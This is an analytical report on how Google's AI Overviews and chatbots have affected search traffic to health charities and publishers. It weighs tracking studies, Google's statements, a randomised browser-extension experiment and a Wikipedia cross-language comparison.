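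Ad requests can fall without any loss of readers. A site that cuts its ads from five per page to three sends 40% fewer requests from the same number of page views, and Digiday reported that some publishers have reduced their advertising to protect prices. Health sites would have had to do this far more than news sites to produce such a large difference, which seems unlikely, so much of the fall in ad requests from health sites probably reflects lost visits.

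Healthline, a large commercial health site, lost 48% of its UK audience in the year to March 2026, according to Tobitt. That period includes the December 2025 core update, so AI Overviews may account for only part of the loss.

*Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) described a British analysis of eight large publishing groups for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, visits from unpaid Google results fell by 7.1% overall but rose by 7% for health and wellness content. Comparing winter with spring does not separate seasonal effects from other causes, and the study ended before AI Overviews had spread as far as they have now.

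The AOP's figures by type of article are more relevant to charities. Across all topics, guides and how-to articles lost more than 20% of their visits from Google, while analysis of health and wellness gained 46%. A page on the symptoms of myeloma is much closer to a guide than to analysis, so a publisher's health section could gain visits overall while pages like Blood Cancer UK's lost them.

Smaller publishers lost a larger share of their search visits. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, which show that search referrals fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% at larger sites. Axios suggests that well-known brands are partly protected because more people visit them directly. If that is right, a small charity for a rare disease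 is at greater risk than Save the Children. However, Chartbeat's clients are publishers, and nobody has published the same comparison for charities.

Publishers' page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, but total page views on Chartbeat's network fell by only 6% from 2024 to 2025. Direct visits and links between pages on the same site made up some of the difference. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of referrals.

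Visits to health charities from AI tools have also grown quickly from almost nothing. Mackereth and Foong found that average visits to a sample of Torchbox's clients rose from about 50 in July 2024 to just over 650 in May 2025, then fell to about 500 in June. The 1,000% rise Blue State reported for American non-profits probably started from a similarly low base.

### Narrowing down the cause

Measuring traffic across a group of websites can rule out explanations that apply to only one of them. A new cookie banner or a reorganised website might reduce one charity's recorded visits, but it is very unlikely that visits to 80 of 100 cultural organisations' websites fell for such reasons in the same few months, so something must have affected most of them at once.

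Changes in Google's rankings are also a less convincing explanation for losses across a large group than for losses at a single charity. Four-fifths of the cultural organisations lost visits, so the sites that gained from any core update would have to be mostly outside the group, which is possible. Mackereth and Foong note that Google has made forum discussions more visible since 2022 and expanded its partnership with Reddit, so some people who once clicked on a charity's page may now read Reddit instead.

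The timing of the fall in visits to British cultural organisations' websites fits the rollout of AI Overviews well. Most of the 2025 fall came after Google extended the feature to entertainment and travel in March. Downs and Unitt describe one museum whose articles usually get fewer visits in summer. After AI Overviews launched in August 2024, visits to those articles never fully recovered from the summer lull, and they fell further after March 2025. Across the group, visits to beginners' guides and glossaries fell most, while visits to pages about events and exhibitions held up better. Blood Cancer UK also lost visits mainly to its explanatory pages. But more people were also using chatbots in the spring of 2025, which would produce much the same pattern.

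The comparison between topics has the same weakness. PPC Land observed that, in Index Exchange's data, topics with larger increases in AI Overviews tended to have larger falls in ad requests. But topics that Google can summarise easily are usually easy for ChatGPT to explain too, so the correlation could appear even if chatbots had caused most of the losses.

Data on a single search term can at least separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of a lower ranking. Allegiance Group, an American agency for non-profits, described a health organisation that got 40,000 fewer clicks from the search "protein in urine" over six months, comparing the periods before and after AI Overviews appeared. The AI Overview cited the organisation's website, which still ranked first, so a lower ranking cannot explain the loss. But people might have searched for the phrase less often or asked a chatbot instead.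 Allegiance Group doesn't give the number of impressions for the phrase, which would help to settle this. An agency that picks one example to publish is also likely to pick a dramatic one.

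## What tracked searches show, and Google's reply

A loss of clicks from one search phrase, such as "protein in urine", may be a fluke. Larger studies compare thousands or millions of searches with and without an AI Overview, and generally find fewer clicks when one appears. But the two groups contain different kinds of search, so part of the gap may have existed before Google introduced the summaries.

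### Browsing records from 900 Americans

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew repeated each search in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Counting both kinds of link, they clicked in 9% of visits to pages with a summary, which is 40% less often than on pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

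At a click rate of 1%, if 1,000 people see a summary that cites a charity, about ten will click on any of the summary's links. Most summaries cited at least three sources, so some of those ten will go to a site other than the charity's.

Pew collected the results pages up to six weeks after the original searches, so it probably counted some people as having seen a summary when they hadn't, and others as not having seen one when they had. Mixing the two groups this way usually makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

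### Why the two groups of searches differ

A larger problem is that Google adds AI Overviews to some kinds of searches more often than others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a word such as "what" or "why" produced a summary, compared with 8% of one- or two-word searches.

Suppose that before AI Overviews existed, people clicked on a result after 20% of searches like "Blood Cancer UK forum" but only 10% of searches like "is MGUS a cancer", because a featured snippet often answered the question. Google then adds AI Overviews to the questions only, and people keep clicking at the same rates. A researcher would find clicks after 10% of searches with an AI Overview and 20% of those without, and might conclude that AI Overviews had halved clicks even though they had no effect.

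Pew's comparison could also understate the effect of AI Overviews. People who search for "weather" rarely click on anything, and many searches without an AI Overview might be like that. Pew doesn't adjust for bias in either direction. A better method is to check how often people clicked after the same searches before AI Overviews arrived.

### The same searches before and after

Ahrefs, whose traffic estimates Tank used, took this approach in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026). The study compared 150,000 search phrases that had an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 that had none. The second group contained only informational searches, in which people want to learn something rather than buy a product or reach a particular website. The table gives the average desktop click-through rate of the top result.

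| | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with an AI Overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | −78% |
| Phrases without one | 7.6% | 3.9% | −49% |

In 2023, before the launch, people clicked on the top result almost equally often in both groups, so the phrases in this sample that later got AI Overviews had not always drawn fewer clicks. Law assumed that without AI Overviews, the first group's click rate would have fallen by the same proportion as the second's, to 3.7%. The actual rate was 1.6%, which is 58% lower. In April 2025, the same calculation for rates one year apart had given a reduction of 34.5%.

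The 58% is a share of the clicks a top page would have got in 2025 without AI Overviews. Law misreads it as a share of the clicks the page could once get, writing that Google now keeps 58 of every 100. Of every 100 clicks in 2023, about 49 would have been lost anyway, about 30 more were lost because of AI Overviews, and 22 remained. By this method, AI Overviews caused less than half of the total decline.

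Law suggests that other features of the results page, such as featured snippets and boxes of news stories, explain the fall in the second group. Part of that fall may also be a measurement error, because the click-through rates come from Google's Search Console, which was still overcounting impressions in December 2025. If the error affected both groups equally, it does not change the 58% figure.

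The estimated loss was smaller for results further down the page, at 51% for the second result and 19% for the tenth.

### Signs that the decline was levelling off

For 14 months, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tracked a fixed set of 5.47 million searches, in which 53 brands appeared. Its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) labelled each search by whether it had an AI Overview at the most recent check, and applied that label to every earlier month.

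| Organic click-through rate | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.56% | 3.15% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

In February 2025 people clicked slightly more often in the group with AI Overviews than in the group without them, so here too the gap can't be a long-standing difference between questions and other searches. By December the click rate in the group with AI Overviews had fallen by almost two-thirds, and over the next two months it regained about half of that loss.

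Comparing one February with the next avoids most seasonal effects. The rate fell by 34% in the group with AI Overviews and rose by 21% in the group without them. By Law's method, the effect would be about 45%, but that figure depends on why the rate rose in the second group. Seer isn't sure, but suggests that AI Overviews had taken over the quick questions, leaving searches by people who wanted to click. However, each search kept the same label throughout the study, so none could move between groups. In an earlier edition, with fewer brands, Seer had found a 41% fall over one year for searches without an AI Overview. Because the comparison group's rate varies so much, 45% is only a rough estimate.

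The recovery is also uncertain. Seer says it could be a seasonal bounce, and the data end before Google's layout changes of May and August 2026.

Seer's data also include a case where the click-through rate fell without a loss of visits. Between September and October 2025, the rate for brands cited in AI Overviews halved, from 2.52% to 1.21%, because impressions doubled while clicks stayed at about 400,000. In November, though, clicks fell by a quarter.

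Seer's advice to get cited rests on weaker evidence. In informational searches, brands cited in the AI Overview got 120% more clicks per impression than uncited brands. But one client with a very low click rate accounted for 47% of the uncited group's impressions. Without that client, the advantage falls to about 29%. Seer adds that it can't claim causation, since well-known brands are more likely to be cited.

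### Searches that end without a click

*Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), by the audience research company SparkToro, measured all searches together. It used Similarweb's records of desktop and mobile browsing and found that 68% of American Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click, up from 60.5% in 2024. SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube, Google Maps or an advertiser as a click, so fewer than 32% of searches led to an outside website through an unpaid link.

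Britain had the highest share of searches ending without a click among the six countries in SparkToro's follow-up, at 69.5% according to Searchlab (2026). If Save the Children meant the same measure when it told McPhee that up to 60% of searches end without a click, its figure was out of date.

SparkToro writes that AI Overviews "almost certainly" drove the increase since 2024 in searches that end without a click. But its figures don't separate searches with an AI Overview from the rest, and about 45% of searches already ended without a click ten years ago. The 2024 figure also came from a different company's panel of users, so some of the change may reflect who was in each panel.

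By a rough calculation, AI Overviews could account for most of the rise in searches without a click. SparkToro estimates that they appear on at least 20% of searches and cut clicks by nearly 60%. If people used to click after about 40% of those searches, the overall share of searches without a click would rise by just under five percentage points, compared with an observed rise of 7.5. If AI Overviews appeared on 43% of searches, as Similarweb reported for the United States, the rise would be about ten points, more than was observed. AI Mode contributed very little, since only 0.34% of searches led to it in those months.

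### Google's case

In August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year (Reid, 2025). She said that people were searching more and asking longer questions, and that AI Overviews showed them more links. She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defines as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results.

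Reid rejected outside reports of dramatic losses, writing that they often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or traffic changes that predated the AI features. Google had made a similar objection to zero-click figures before it launched AI Overviews. It argued that the figures were based on a misunderstanding of how people use Search and left out actions such as phoning a business from the results page.

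These objections apply more to some of the evidence than to the rest. "Protein in urine" is an isolated example, and in a simple comparison like Pew's, a difference between searches can look like an effect of AI. Ahrefs' comparison starts before the launch, so it includes earlier changes, but Law used the second group of phrases to remove them.

Reid also accepted that some websites lose visits, since people who want a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, may stop at the AI answer. Other traffic was moving towards forums, videos and first-hand accounts. In an interview summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes one fact and leaves. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* that she said again in November 2026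 that AI can easily replace some websites but not others.

Blood Cancer UK's figures closely match this description, as its disease pages lost views while its forum grew. The Mental Health Foundation's Lee Batchelor told McPhee that people who still visit its website often seem to arrive with a clearer purpose, which is roughly what Google means by higher quality. So Google and the charities may agree about what is happening but disagree about how much it matters. If someone reads that MGUS is usually harmless and closes the page after ten seconds, Google considers the visit a bounce, but the charity has done its job and had a chance to show that person its helpline number.

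Google does not seem to have replied to the charities directly. Press Gazette's article contains no response from the company, and Reid's post doesn't mention charities or health websites.

### What Google has not published

Critics answered that nobody outside Google can check these claims. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* said Reid never explains what "relatively stable" means. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted that Google doesn't disclose how many searches lead to a click or how many it answers fully on its own page.

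Google's claim could be true even if SparkToro's figures are right, provided people now search more. For example, 1,000 searches with a 40% click rate produce 400 clicks, and so do 1,250 searches with a 32% click rate. The number of searches would have to grow by a quarter, and Google hasn't published the figures that would show whether it has. Even then, the clicks could go to different websites, since extra searches about holidays wouldn't bring visitors to a page on myeloma.

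Publishers' visits from Google don't look stable. Nineteen companies in an American trade body reported that visits from Google search were typically 10% lower in May and June 2025 than a year earlier (Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*). Chartbeat later reported a 34% fall during 2025. But both figures cover only publishers, so they can't disprove a claim about the whole web, where Reddit and YouTube may have gained the visits that publishers lost.

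The claim about quality is easier to test from outside Google. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits that people quickly abandoned, the remaining clicks should be better than clicks from search pages without an AI Overview. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that found no measurable difference in how quickly people left a website or how long they stayed.

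### The new figures in Search Console

On 1 December 2026, Google began giving website owners data on clicks and click-through rates in the Search Console report on its AI features, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

In its most recent statement on traffic, which came with the new data, Google said its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", and that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Reid had said that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day. Search Engine Journal had already pointed out in July, when Google gave the weekly figure, that such round numbers don't show what share of clicks comes from AI features. Two billion clicks a week would be 14% of the total if Search sends two billion a day, but 2% if it sends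 14 billion a day.

The claim about half of sites is also weaker than it sounds, since the other half do no better or do worse. Google counts impressions for ordinary links even when nobody sees them, but counts links inside an AI Overview only when they are seen. A charity's link could therefore have a higher click-through rate in an AI Overview even if the same share of people who see it click on it in both places.

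Early checks by outsiders found less favourable results than Google had claimed. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported that across ten sites the click-through rate in AI features was less than half the rate in web search. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reported that, in a group of mostly publishers' sites, AI impressions had risen on all of them but the click-through rate had fallen on most. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that other site owners had posted better results.

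Blood Cancer UK could now look up how often AI answers showed a link to its leukaemia page and how many people clicked on it. It could not separate AI Overviews from AI Mode, because the report combines them. It also could not look up "what is MGUS", because Google groups searches into topics and withholds the individual phrases for privacy reasons. Wilson-Beales notes that the reports also can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

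## The experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned about a thousand Americans to see or not see AI Overviews, and found that the summaries reduced organic clicks by 38%. Random assignment separates the effect of an AI Overview from the effect of the kind of search that brings one up, which a comparison of tracked searches can't fully do. The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of a charity's loss of visits could be due to AI Overviews.

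### How the experiment worked

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that checked whether they had browsed the web regularly over the previous 20 days. This was meant to exclude people who used the computer mostly for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 took part. The researchers also removed 19 people who worked for Google's programme for rating search results.

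The experiment ran in January and February 2026, and each person took part for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension deleted every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode for every search. It recorded each deletion, so the researchers knew which searches would have shown an AI Overview.

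Few people seem to have noticed the deletions. In a survey at the end of the experiment, more than 95% of people in both main groups said they had seen no change to Google or weren't sure. This matters because people who guessed the experiment's purpose might have clicked differently.

The day before the experiment began, the researchers registered a plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, which listed the outcomes and subgroups they would examine. Registering it makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. They recruited fewer than the roughly 1,500 participants they had hoped for, but they calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the shortfall hardly weakens the main result.

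### Why random assignment matters

Pew compared searches that had a summary with different searches that had none. Agarwal and Sen looked only at searches for which Google had produced an AI Overview, and compared people who saw it with people who didn't.

Users were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups asked questions like "is MGUS a cancer" about equally often. If people rarely click after such questions, that lowers both click rates and does not create a difference between them.

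Random assignment also controls for most of the other explanations for the charities' losses. Both groups searched during the same weeks, so a core update, a celebrity's diagnosis or the growth of ChatGPT would have affected them equally. Random groups can still differ by chance, but these two were similar in age, sex, trust in AI and earlier browsing. Google produced AI Overviews for 43% of the control group's searches and 41% of searches in the group that had them hidden, which suggests that the two groups searched for similar things.

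Searches that produced no AI Overview provide a further check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so both groups should have clicked equally often unless one happened to contain people who click more anyway. The group with hidden AI Overviews made 0.66 organic clicks per search and the control group made 0.63, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if the difference is real and is subtracted from the main result, AI Overviews still reduced clicks by about a third.

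### Fewer clicks, and no sign of more searches

The table covers only searches for which Google produced an AI Overview.

| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks on other Google features per search | 0.12 | 0.10 |

AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% and raised the share of zero-click searches by 18 percentage points, an increase of a third. The count of organic clicks includes clicks on links inside the AI Overview, so the 38% loss already allows for the visitors those links brought. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen wrote that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

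Searches that led to any organic click averaged about 1.3 or 1.4 clicks in both groups. The loss therefore came almost entirely from more searches ending without one.

Clicks on advertisements didn't change, but they were so rare that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. This result is therefore weak evidence that Google Ad Grants can protect a charity from losing visits.

Reid had argued that people search more when Google shows AI Overviews, which could make up for a lower click rate. People in the control group averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and those with AI Overviews hidden averaged about five fewer. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 searches either way, so the experiment cannot rule out that AI Overviews increase searching by as much as a quarter.

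The number of clicks per person is more conclusive because it includes the effect of any extra searches. On searches that produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made about 16 organic clicks each over the two weeks, while people who didn't see it made 23 to 24. If AI Overviews led people to search more, the extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

### The position of the AI Overview

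Google placed more than 80% of the AI Overviews at the very top of the page, and the whole effect came from those. People made 0.32 organic clicks per search when they saw an AI Overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it, a reduction of 47%. When the AI Overview was further down, they made 0.68 clicks when it was shown and 0.69 when it was hidden.

The first organic result lost the most clicks. It got 0.12 clicks per search below an AI Overview at the top of the page, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the AI Overview, a loss of roughly half. Law estimated a somewhat larger loss of 58% for the top result. A charity whose page ranks first has more clicks to lose than one ranked sixth.

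Moving AI Overviews down the page might not restore these clicks. Google chose their positions, and it may put them lower on searches where people already intend to visit a website. The researchers would have had to randomize the position as well to test whether moving them makes a difference.

### What the June revision added

Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026. The main figures barely changed, at 0.37 clicks per search when an AI Overview appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, became 39.8%, the number most news reports quote.

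The revision divides searches by purpose. Informational searches made up 71% of the total, and 53% of them brought up an AI Overview, according to Southern. The rate was 15% for navigational searches, in which people want a particular website, and 6% for transactional ones, in which they want to buy or do something. Hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks per informational search. It had no measurable effect on clicks from the other two types, though these were far less common.

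By these shares, more than nine in ten of the searches with an AI Overview were informational, so the 39.8% mostly reflects searches of that kind, which include "symptoms of myeloma" but not "Blood Cancer UK forum". The experiment therefore supports Keightley's view that AI Overviews take visits mainly from pages that answer factual questions.

People who search for a charity by name may now also stop at Google's AI summary instead of visiting the charity's website. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that Ahrefs tracked American searches for the names of 100 global brands. On 1 July 2026, five of the 98 usable results pages had an AI Overview, and by 30 September, 63 of 100 did. Google may not treat charities' names the same way, and Ahrefs' counts do not show what happened to clicks.

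The revision also gives figures from its test of Reid's claim about "bounce" clicks. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further action.

By a rough calculation, this result is far from what Reid's claim would predict. For every 100 searches with an AI Overview, the control group made 37 clicks, about seven of which were very short visits. The group with AI Overviews hidden made 62 clicks. If all 25 extra clicks had been very short visits, such visits would have made up about 32 of the 62, or half. The actual share was 18%, so most of the visits that AI Overviews prevented seem to have been ordinary ones.

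Google may define quality differently. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said the researchers could not see whether people later bought anything, and that Google may have a much larger sample. The researchers also could not have seen whether someone phoned a helpline, which matters more to a health charity than the length of the visit.

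The researchers swapped the two main groups after the first two weeks. People who began to see AI Overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. This is further evidence that AI Overviews caused the difference, rather than some trait of the people in one group. However, participants were free to remove the extension by then, and only about 60% kept it.

### Satisfaction, and the AI Mode group

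People in both main groups gave Google about four out of five for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The ratings were almost identical whether or not people had seen AI Overviews.

The survey shows that people didn't miss AI Overviews enough to rate Google lower without them. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) goes further than this result in concluding that AI Overviews "give users nothing". Agarwal told Seufert that people may have forgotten small gains in convenience by the end of two weeks. The survey questions were also about Google in general, so someone who got one very useful answer about a blood test might have given the same score as everyone else. The survey didn't test whether people came away with correct information.

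People in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group did, so the survey could detect strong dislike. They also made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all searches.

These AI Mode results are much less reliable than the main ones, and Agarwal and Sen treat them as exploratory. Many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. The researchers also counted a whole conversation in AI Mode as one search, no matter how many questions it contained, so the true number of clicks per question may be even lower.

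Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published a second experiment in August 2026. They also concluded that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving people's experience (Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research*).

### How much of a charity's loss this can explain

The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. The effect on a website's total clicks from Google also depends on how often searches show one.

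Suppose people make 1,000 searches that could lead to a charity's website, and their clicks follow the averages in the experiment. At a trigger rate of 42%, Google shows an AI Overview on 420 of the searches. Those produce about 160 clicks (420 × 0.38), instead of about 256 without the AI Overview (420 × 0.61). The other 580 searches produce about 365 clicks either way (580 × 0.63). The total falls from about 622 to 525, or by 15.5%. The difference was almost the same in the participants' own totals. Over the two weeks, people who saw AI Overviews made about 51 organic clicks each, compared with about 60 for people who didn't.

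| Trigger rate | Clicks without AI Overviews | Clicks with AI Overviews | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 622 | 530 | 14.8% |
| 42% | 622 | 525 | 15.5% |
| 70% | 616 | 455 | 26.1% |

The last row uses 70% because researchers have found about that rate for searches about medical conditions. Its 26% and the 27% fall at The Brain Tumour Charity measure different things. The 26% is the estimated difference between having AI Overviews and not having them. The charity compared one year with the year before, when Google was already showing AI Overviews in Britain.

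A fairer comparison would assume that the share of the charity's searches showing an AI Overview rose from 40% to 70% within the year. Clicks would then have fallen from 530 to 455, or about 14%. Nobody has published the actual rates for these searches, so this is only an illustration, but it assumes a large increase.

On these assumptions, AI Overviews would explain about half of the 27% fall, or less if some of the charity's visitors did not come from search. If their effect was as strong as in the experiment, AI Overviews could have caused a 27% fall in clicks on their own only by spreading in a single year from none of the charity's searches to 68% of them, or from 20% to about 83%.

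Other causes of modest size could make up the difference. If AI Overviews reduced clicks by 14% and people also made 15% fewer relevant searches on Google, the combined fall would be 27%.

The 53% fall in views of Blood Cancer UK's leukaemia page is much harder to explain. Even in the extreme case, where Google went from showing no AI Overviews on searches for leukaemia to showing one at the top of every results page, the experiment's results would imply a fall of only about 47%.

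A rise from 40% to 70% in the share of searches that show an AI Overview could not by itself cut clicks by 53%. Even if nobody clicked on a page with an AI Overview, clicks would only halve, because the share of searches without one would drop from 60% to 30%. For a 53% fall, AI Overviews must also have become much better at keeping people on Google during the year, with clicks per search with an AI Overview dropping from 0.38 to about 0.09.

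So either AI Overviews have a much stronger effect on searches about leukaemia than on searches in general, or something else also reduced views of the page. The falls on Blood Cancer UK's other disease pages were smaller, from 17% to 45%. These are all below the 47% limit, so AI Overviews alone could account for them, but AI Overviews would have had to spread very quickly to cause the larger of these falls on their own.

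### Why the effect could differ for British health charities

Participants searched for whatever they liked, and the researchers did not report results for health searches or charity websites. Sen told Seufert that a thousand people were too few for reliable results on small subgroups. A summary might satisfy someone looking up what MGUS means more than it satisfies the average searcher. Someone just diagnosed with leukaemia might instead read the summary and then open three websites.

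The effect may be stronger for some charities. Hiding AI Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among people older than 37, the median age, but only 0.18 among the rest. Blood cancers are more common in older people, so a blood cancer charity's readers may be more likely than the average participant to read the summary without clicking through.

However, the effect was also larger among people who felt comfortable with AI tools. People who do online studies for money may be more comfortable with these tools than the British public is, so the experiment may overstate the loss for the public.

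The experiment left out phones, where an AI Overview takes up more of the screen and pushes links further out of sight. The effect could be larger on phones, but people also use them for different kinds of search, so the desktop result can't simply be scaled up.

The experiment may also somewhat overstate how many visits charities have lost since 2023. When the extension hid an AI Overview, the ordinary results moved up. Without AI Overviews, Google might have shown a featured snippet above some of those results, as it did in 2023, and the snippet would have taken some of the clicks.

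Two weeks is also a short time. Sen said people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews, which would reduce the effect, or Google might make Search more like AI Mode, which would increase it. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells search tools, argues that the swap between groups shows people will not adapt. But the swap shows only that people respond quickly when an AI Overview appears or disappears, which is little evidence of what their habits would be after two years.

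The same article calls 39.8% a "floor" for the design Google introduced in late August 2026, in which some AI Overviews open in full. A larger effect is plausible, since the experiment tested the version with a "Show more" button. But Google had also made links more prominent in May, and no experiment has yet measured the combined effect of these changes.

The experiment also leaves out people who stopped using Google for some questions. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked desktop browsing by American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People opened an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches, although they also use ChatGPT for many tasks that would never have led to a website.

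The number of searches that have moved is less certain. Households that began to use ChatGPT regularly were making about 39% fewer searches after 20 to 30 weeks than otherwise expected, but they had chosen when to start, and their need for information may have changed at the same time. Shi and colleagues also studied a change that households did not choose. In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Among households that already used ChatGPT without an account, searches on Google and similar engines showed no detectable change overall, but they fell by 36% among those that had searched less to begin with. A 15% drop in Google searches about brain tumours is therefore possible, but these results do not show that one happened.

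## What the rollout did to visits to Wikipedia

The experiment followed about a thousand paid participants for a few weeks. With Wikipedia, researchers can measure the effect on a whole website over many months, because visit counts for each article in each language are public. Wikipedia also resembles a charity's information pages more than a newspaper does, because it is free and factual, carries no advertising, and is run by a non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation, that relies on donations and volunteers.

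*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5% in 2024. The experiment found a 38% reduction in clicks, but the two results differ less than these figures suggest.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's own figures

In October 2025 the Foundation reported that people had viewed about 8% fewer Wikipedia pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller, a senior director at the Foundation, attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and mentioned search engines that answer questions directly (Cyber Daily, *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic*, 2025). The Foundation worried that a smaller audience would mean fewer donors and fewer volunteers to update articles (ETCentric, *AI Search and Social Video Have Impact on Wikipedia Traffic*,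 2025).

Human traffic seemed to be holding up until the Foundation improved its bot detection and discovered the fall. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to come from bots imitating human readers.

This correction makes the 8% fall less certain. The Foundation's chart shows revised counts only from April 2025 onwards. If similar bots visited in 2024 and are still counted as people in that year's figures, some of the fall comes from removing bots from only one of the two years.

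Misclassifying even a small share of bots could distort the measured change in human visits. Pew Research Center puts human page views at an average of 508 million a day over the past decade, or about 185 billion a year, and bot views at more than 88 billion in 2025. An 8% fall in human views would be about 15 billion a year. Wrongly counting one in six bot views as human could hide or create a change of that size.

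The 8% figure also covers every language and every way of reaching Wikipedia, so it can't show how much of the fall AI Overviews caused. Many reference sites were losing visitors before Google launched the feature. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* found that traffic fell at 36 of the 50 largest information websites between March 2022 and March 2025.

Chatbots may also have contributed to the fall in visits. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that don't, and concluded that people use Wikipedia less where ChatGPT offers similar content. Researchers at King's College London found no overall fall in Wikipedia use after ChatGPT's launch, but use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available.

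### The same articles in English, German and French

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the order in which countries received AI Overviews to separate their effect from other changes. Google launched the feature across the United States in May 2024, but Germany and France did not have it that year. Many readers of an English article about myeloma could therefore see an AI Overview, while very few readers of the German article could.

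The researchers used Wikimedia's monthly clickstream files, which count how often readers reach each article from a search engine. They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions, and followed both sets from December 2023 to December 2024. They compared the change in search visits to the English articles with the change for the versions in the other language, a method called difference-in-differences.

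Average search visits to the English articles were 15.7% lower from May to December than in the five months before. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%. The table applies those changes to two imaginary articles that each began with 1,000 visits a month.

| | English article | German article |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly search visits before May 2024 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monthly search visits from May 2024 | 843 | 892 |
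| Change | −157 | −108 |

If the English article had followed the same path as the German one, it would have had 892 visits. It had 843, which is 49 fewer, or about 5.5%. Under this method, only those 49 lost visits count as the effect of AI Overviews. The article would have lost another 108 anyway, perhaps because people look up less in summer. Someone who compared only the English figures before and after the launch would have blamed AI Overviews for all 157 lost visits, about three times as many.

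The October 2026 version of the paper gives a fall of 5.45% in the comparison with German (margin of error about 3% to 8%) and 4.82% in the comparison with French (about 2% to 7%). The average of the two results means roughly 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month. That total excludes any further articles those readers would have opened on the site.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

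Difference-in-differences works only if visits in both languages would have changed by the same percentage without AI Overviews. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether visits in the two languages followed similar trends before the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant difference in trend between December 2023 and April 2024. They also tested a false launch date of March 2024 and found no significant fall in English visits after it.

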